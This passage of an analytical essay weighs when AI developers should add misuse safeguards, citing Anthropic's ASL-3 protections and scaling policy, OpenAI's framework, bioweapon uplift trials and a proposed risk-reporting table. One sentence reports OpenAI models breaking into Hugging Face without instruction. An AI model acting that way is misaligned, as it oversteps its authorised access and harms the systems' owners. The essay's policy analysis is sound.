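| Test first, and publish only if the model is safe | $33.75 billion | None | $33.75 billion |

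In a simple comparison, the benefit of publishing now exceeds the harm, but testing first is worth $20 billion more. A real test would be less conclusive, which would reduce that difference.

### How developers have decided

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them if a model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below it.

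Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials lasting up to two days in which people with an unprotected Claude model wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with far fewer critical mistakes, than people with only the internet. An earlier laboratory pilot with eight people had found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be a smaller barrier than many believe. In the later Active Site trial, only nine of 153 participants finished a harder set of tasks, which suggests the opposite.

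The new protections were narrow, which limited their drawbacks. The filters were meant to stop long, connected help with a weapon, and Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing cleared the model. Instead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and to cover a wider range of uses once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In November 2026 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

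A safeguard can also prevent less harm than its design suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters did not cover contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. The added risk was probably small because contractors are a far smaller group than the public, but any estimate of the share of harm a filter prevents has to allow for such lapses.

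OpenAI has acted on similar grounds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, had fewer options, because users can strip the filters from a downloaded model. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company instead removed cyberattack material from the training of its October model. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so a criminal who switches to the new one still gets a much better tool. Still, leaving knowledge out of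 a model is one of the few protections that remain after a download, although someone with the right data and enough computing power may be able to add that knowledge.

### The place of intent in the frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when Opus 4 came out allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had added the required safeguards and checked that the model needed no further ones. Evidence that nobody was trying to make a weapon could not justify a release.

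The July 2026 version still defines its two chemical and biological thresholds by what a model could help people do. One covers helping novices make known weapons, and the other covers helping a well-funded team develop new ones. Neither definition includes a rate of attempts or a number of observed cases.

Intent matters elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs because it considers such teams realistic attackers. It also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That likelihood depends on how many people would try, so a developer could argue that almost nobody would. But Anthropic seems to expect the argument to depend on safeguards, because the measures it lists with this recommendation are restrictions on the model,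 detection of misuse and protection against theft.

OpenAI's definition of High capability does not mention observed misuse. Its framework covers only severe harms that are either instantaneous or irreparable, which roughly separates harms like epidemics from harms like fraud. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, as quoted by Righetti, includes "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", which specifies the size of the harm but not its probability.

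It makes sense to leave intent out of the trigger, because a developer can test capability before release, whereas a trigger based on attacks would work only after an attack had happened. Leaving intent out makes less sense when choosing how strong the response should be, because whether the $5 billion filter is worth the money depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

As models improve, a rule that requires proof of safety will apply to more of them. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

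### The case for precaution

People who want safeguards before there is evidence of misuse are mostly right that nobody can observe intent in time when a lone attacker has downloaded a model. Their argument is weaker for people who use a developer's own service, since the developer can read their requests, and it is wrong for fraud, where attempts are common enough to count. Anthropic says that governments know more than it does about potential attackers' plans. A developer that can ask a government has less reason to treat intent as unknowable, although even a government may miss a person who has told nobody.

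The fact that nobody can recall published weights is the strongest argument for acting on capability alone, because it has no exceptions. It applies equally to stolen weights, which is why ASL-3 includes more than 100 security controls. It is not a reason to restrict a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can tighten the filters at any time.

Publishing a model adds less danger if an equally capable one is already available. But if every developer uses this argument, they could all end up without protections. Anthropic's current policy allows the argument, but if it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead while the overall risk is high, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but not to everything it recommends for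 the industry.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and testing, which is a good reason for each developer to act. But if half of would-be attackers can switch to an unprotected model of equal ability, one company's filter prevents only half as much harm, and the break-even chance for the $5 billion filter rises from 9.5% to 19%.

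### Will a capability that exists be used?

The boldest premise in the case for precaution is that someone will eventually use any capability that exists. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, Talos wrote that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent" and that attackers would eventually supply it.

This is a reasonable forecast for hacking. Thousands of people already want to break into computers, and in November Google reported an attack that AI had run from start to finish. But intent was missing in July, and a criminal would also have needed a comparable model with reduced safeguards.

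Many attackers also lack skill, as Talos's own cases show. One man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of people and had a capable AI model build the whole system, but the operation struggled. He lacked the skill to do most of the engineering himself, and much of the AI's work was repairing its own earlier mistakes. Gmail eventually began limiting his messages.

"Will be used" also means little without a date. On Righetti's central figures, AI help raises the rate of attempts to start an epidemic from one every 115 years to one every 15. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one attempt would be:

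| Period | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8% | 49% |
| 50 years | 35% | 96% |

Given enough time, almost any rate of attempts above zero makes at least one attempt nearly certain, so someone can correctly predict that a capability will be used without knowing whether it will be used this decade. The record for other capabilities is mixed. The United States used atomic bombs within weeks of first testing one, but no state has used one in war in the 81 years since. Attackers ignore the great majority of published software flaws.

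The premise is therefore a good guide when many people already want to do the harm, but not when almost nobody does. The case for precaution against a deliberately caused epidemic is stronger without the premise, because it then requires only a small chance that someone will try to cause one, very large harm if they succeed, and a safeguard that is not too burdensome.

### The case for waiting

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI and biological weapons and found the research young and often speculative. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted a clear account of how AI would lead to harm and a sound way to test it. Someone with a harmful design on a computer still has to turn it into a living agent, grow it, test it and spread it.

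Their demand for better tests was right, and the Active Site trial partly supports their doubts. Their conclusion about risk is out of date, because it concerned the models of 2024. A developer also can't use "no evidence of immediate risk" as a reason to do nothing unless somebody has looked hard enough to find such evidence if it existed, and in 2024 nobody had run a large laboratory trial.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, over decades in many fields, because people and organizations take time to change how they work. That would give society time to adapt. They also want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model. For example, an email service can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

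Slow adoption is a good reason for patience about harms that need many users. But much of the delay in ordinary business comes from safety rules, contracts and fear of lawsuits, which criminals can ignore. The published hacking cases suggest that some criminals adopt AI quickly, although the fraudsters on the Dread forum were slower. The average speed of adoption hardly matters for an epidemic, because one early adopter could be enough to start it.

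The advice to build defenses outside the model is still sound despite these objections. Better email filters and faster detection of outbreaks work against every attacker, including those who use downloaded models and those who use no AI. But these defenses take time to build, and they can replace model safeguards only where they are already good enough.

Biologists raise a different objection, that precaution harms their work now while its benefit is hypothetical. The calculation should include that harm, which may include deaths. Suppose a broad filter causes a one-month delay in a treatment that would save 10,000 people a year, and about 830 people die as a result. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability Righetti describes, a filter that prevents half of the deaths the capability would add saves 600 people a year on average, so it would do more harm than good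 in that year.

These numbers are invented, and blocking most questions doesn't delay anything that important. They are a better argument for narrow filters and wider access for verified scientists than for waiting until an attack to act. A developer could show the trade-off by publishing how often its filters block legitimate researchers and how long it takes to restore their access.

### Reporting capability, intent, opportunity and use separately

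Much of the dispute would be easier to follow if developers published the parts of an assessment separately. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover how people might do harm, what its models can do, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not require a separate estimate of how many people would try to do harm. In one of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, the chapter on new chemical and biological weapons groups usage, capabilities and behavior under one heading. Anthropic describes observed misuse at length in other publications, such as its September 2026 report, so readers have to combine the evidence themselves.

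Here is how a short assessment could look for beginners using the models of mid-2025 to make a dangerous virus:

| Part | Estimate | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–13% of beginners with AI could finish the core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | One trial, in which 4 of 77 did | Moderate for those models, low for newer ones |
| Intent | 0.003–0.3 attempts a year per million capable science graduates | A few past cases, and judgment | Low |
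| Opportunity | Unknown share could get a laboratory and materials, and get past the safeguards | The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and removed the safeguards | Very low |
| Observed use | No publicly known large biological attack with AI help | Public records and developers' reports | High for large attacks, low for failed attempts |

The estimate and the confidence in it need separate columns because a 1% chance can come from thousands of cases or from one person's guess. American intelligence analysts follow a similar rule. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, they must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence.

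Below the table, the developer would state its overall estimate of harm, the cost of each safeguard it considered, the share of harm it expects each safeguard to prevent, and a result that would change its decision. It could do this without naming a suspect or describing a method. A reader who thinks the range for intent is ten times too high could change that line and see whether the safeguard is still worth its cost.
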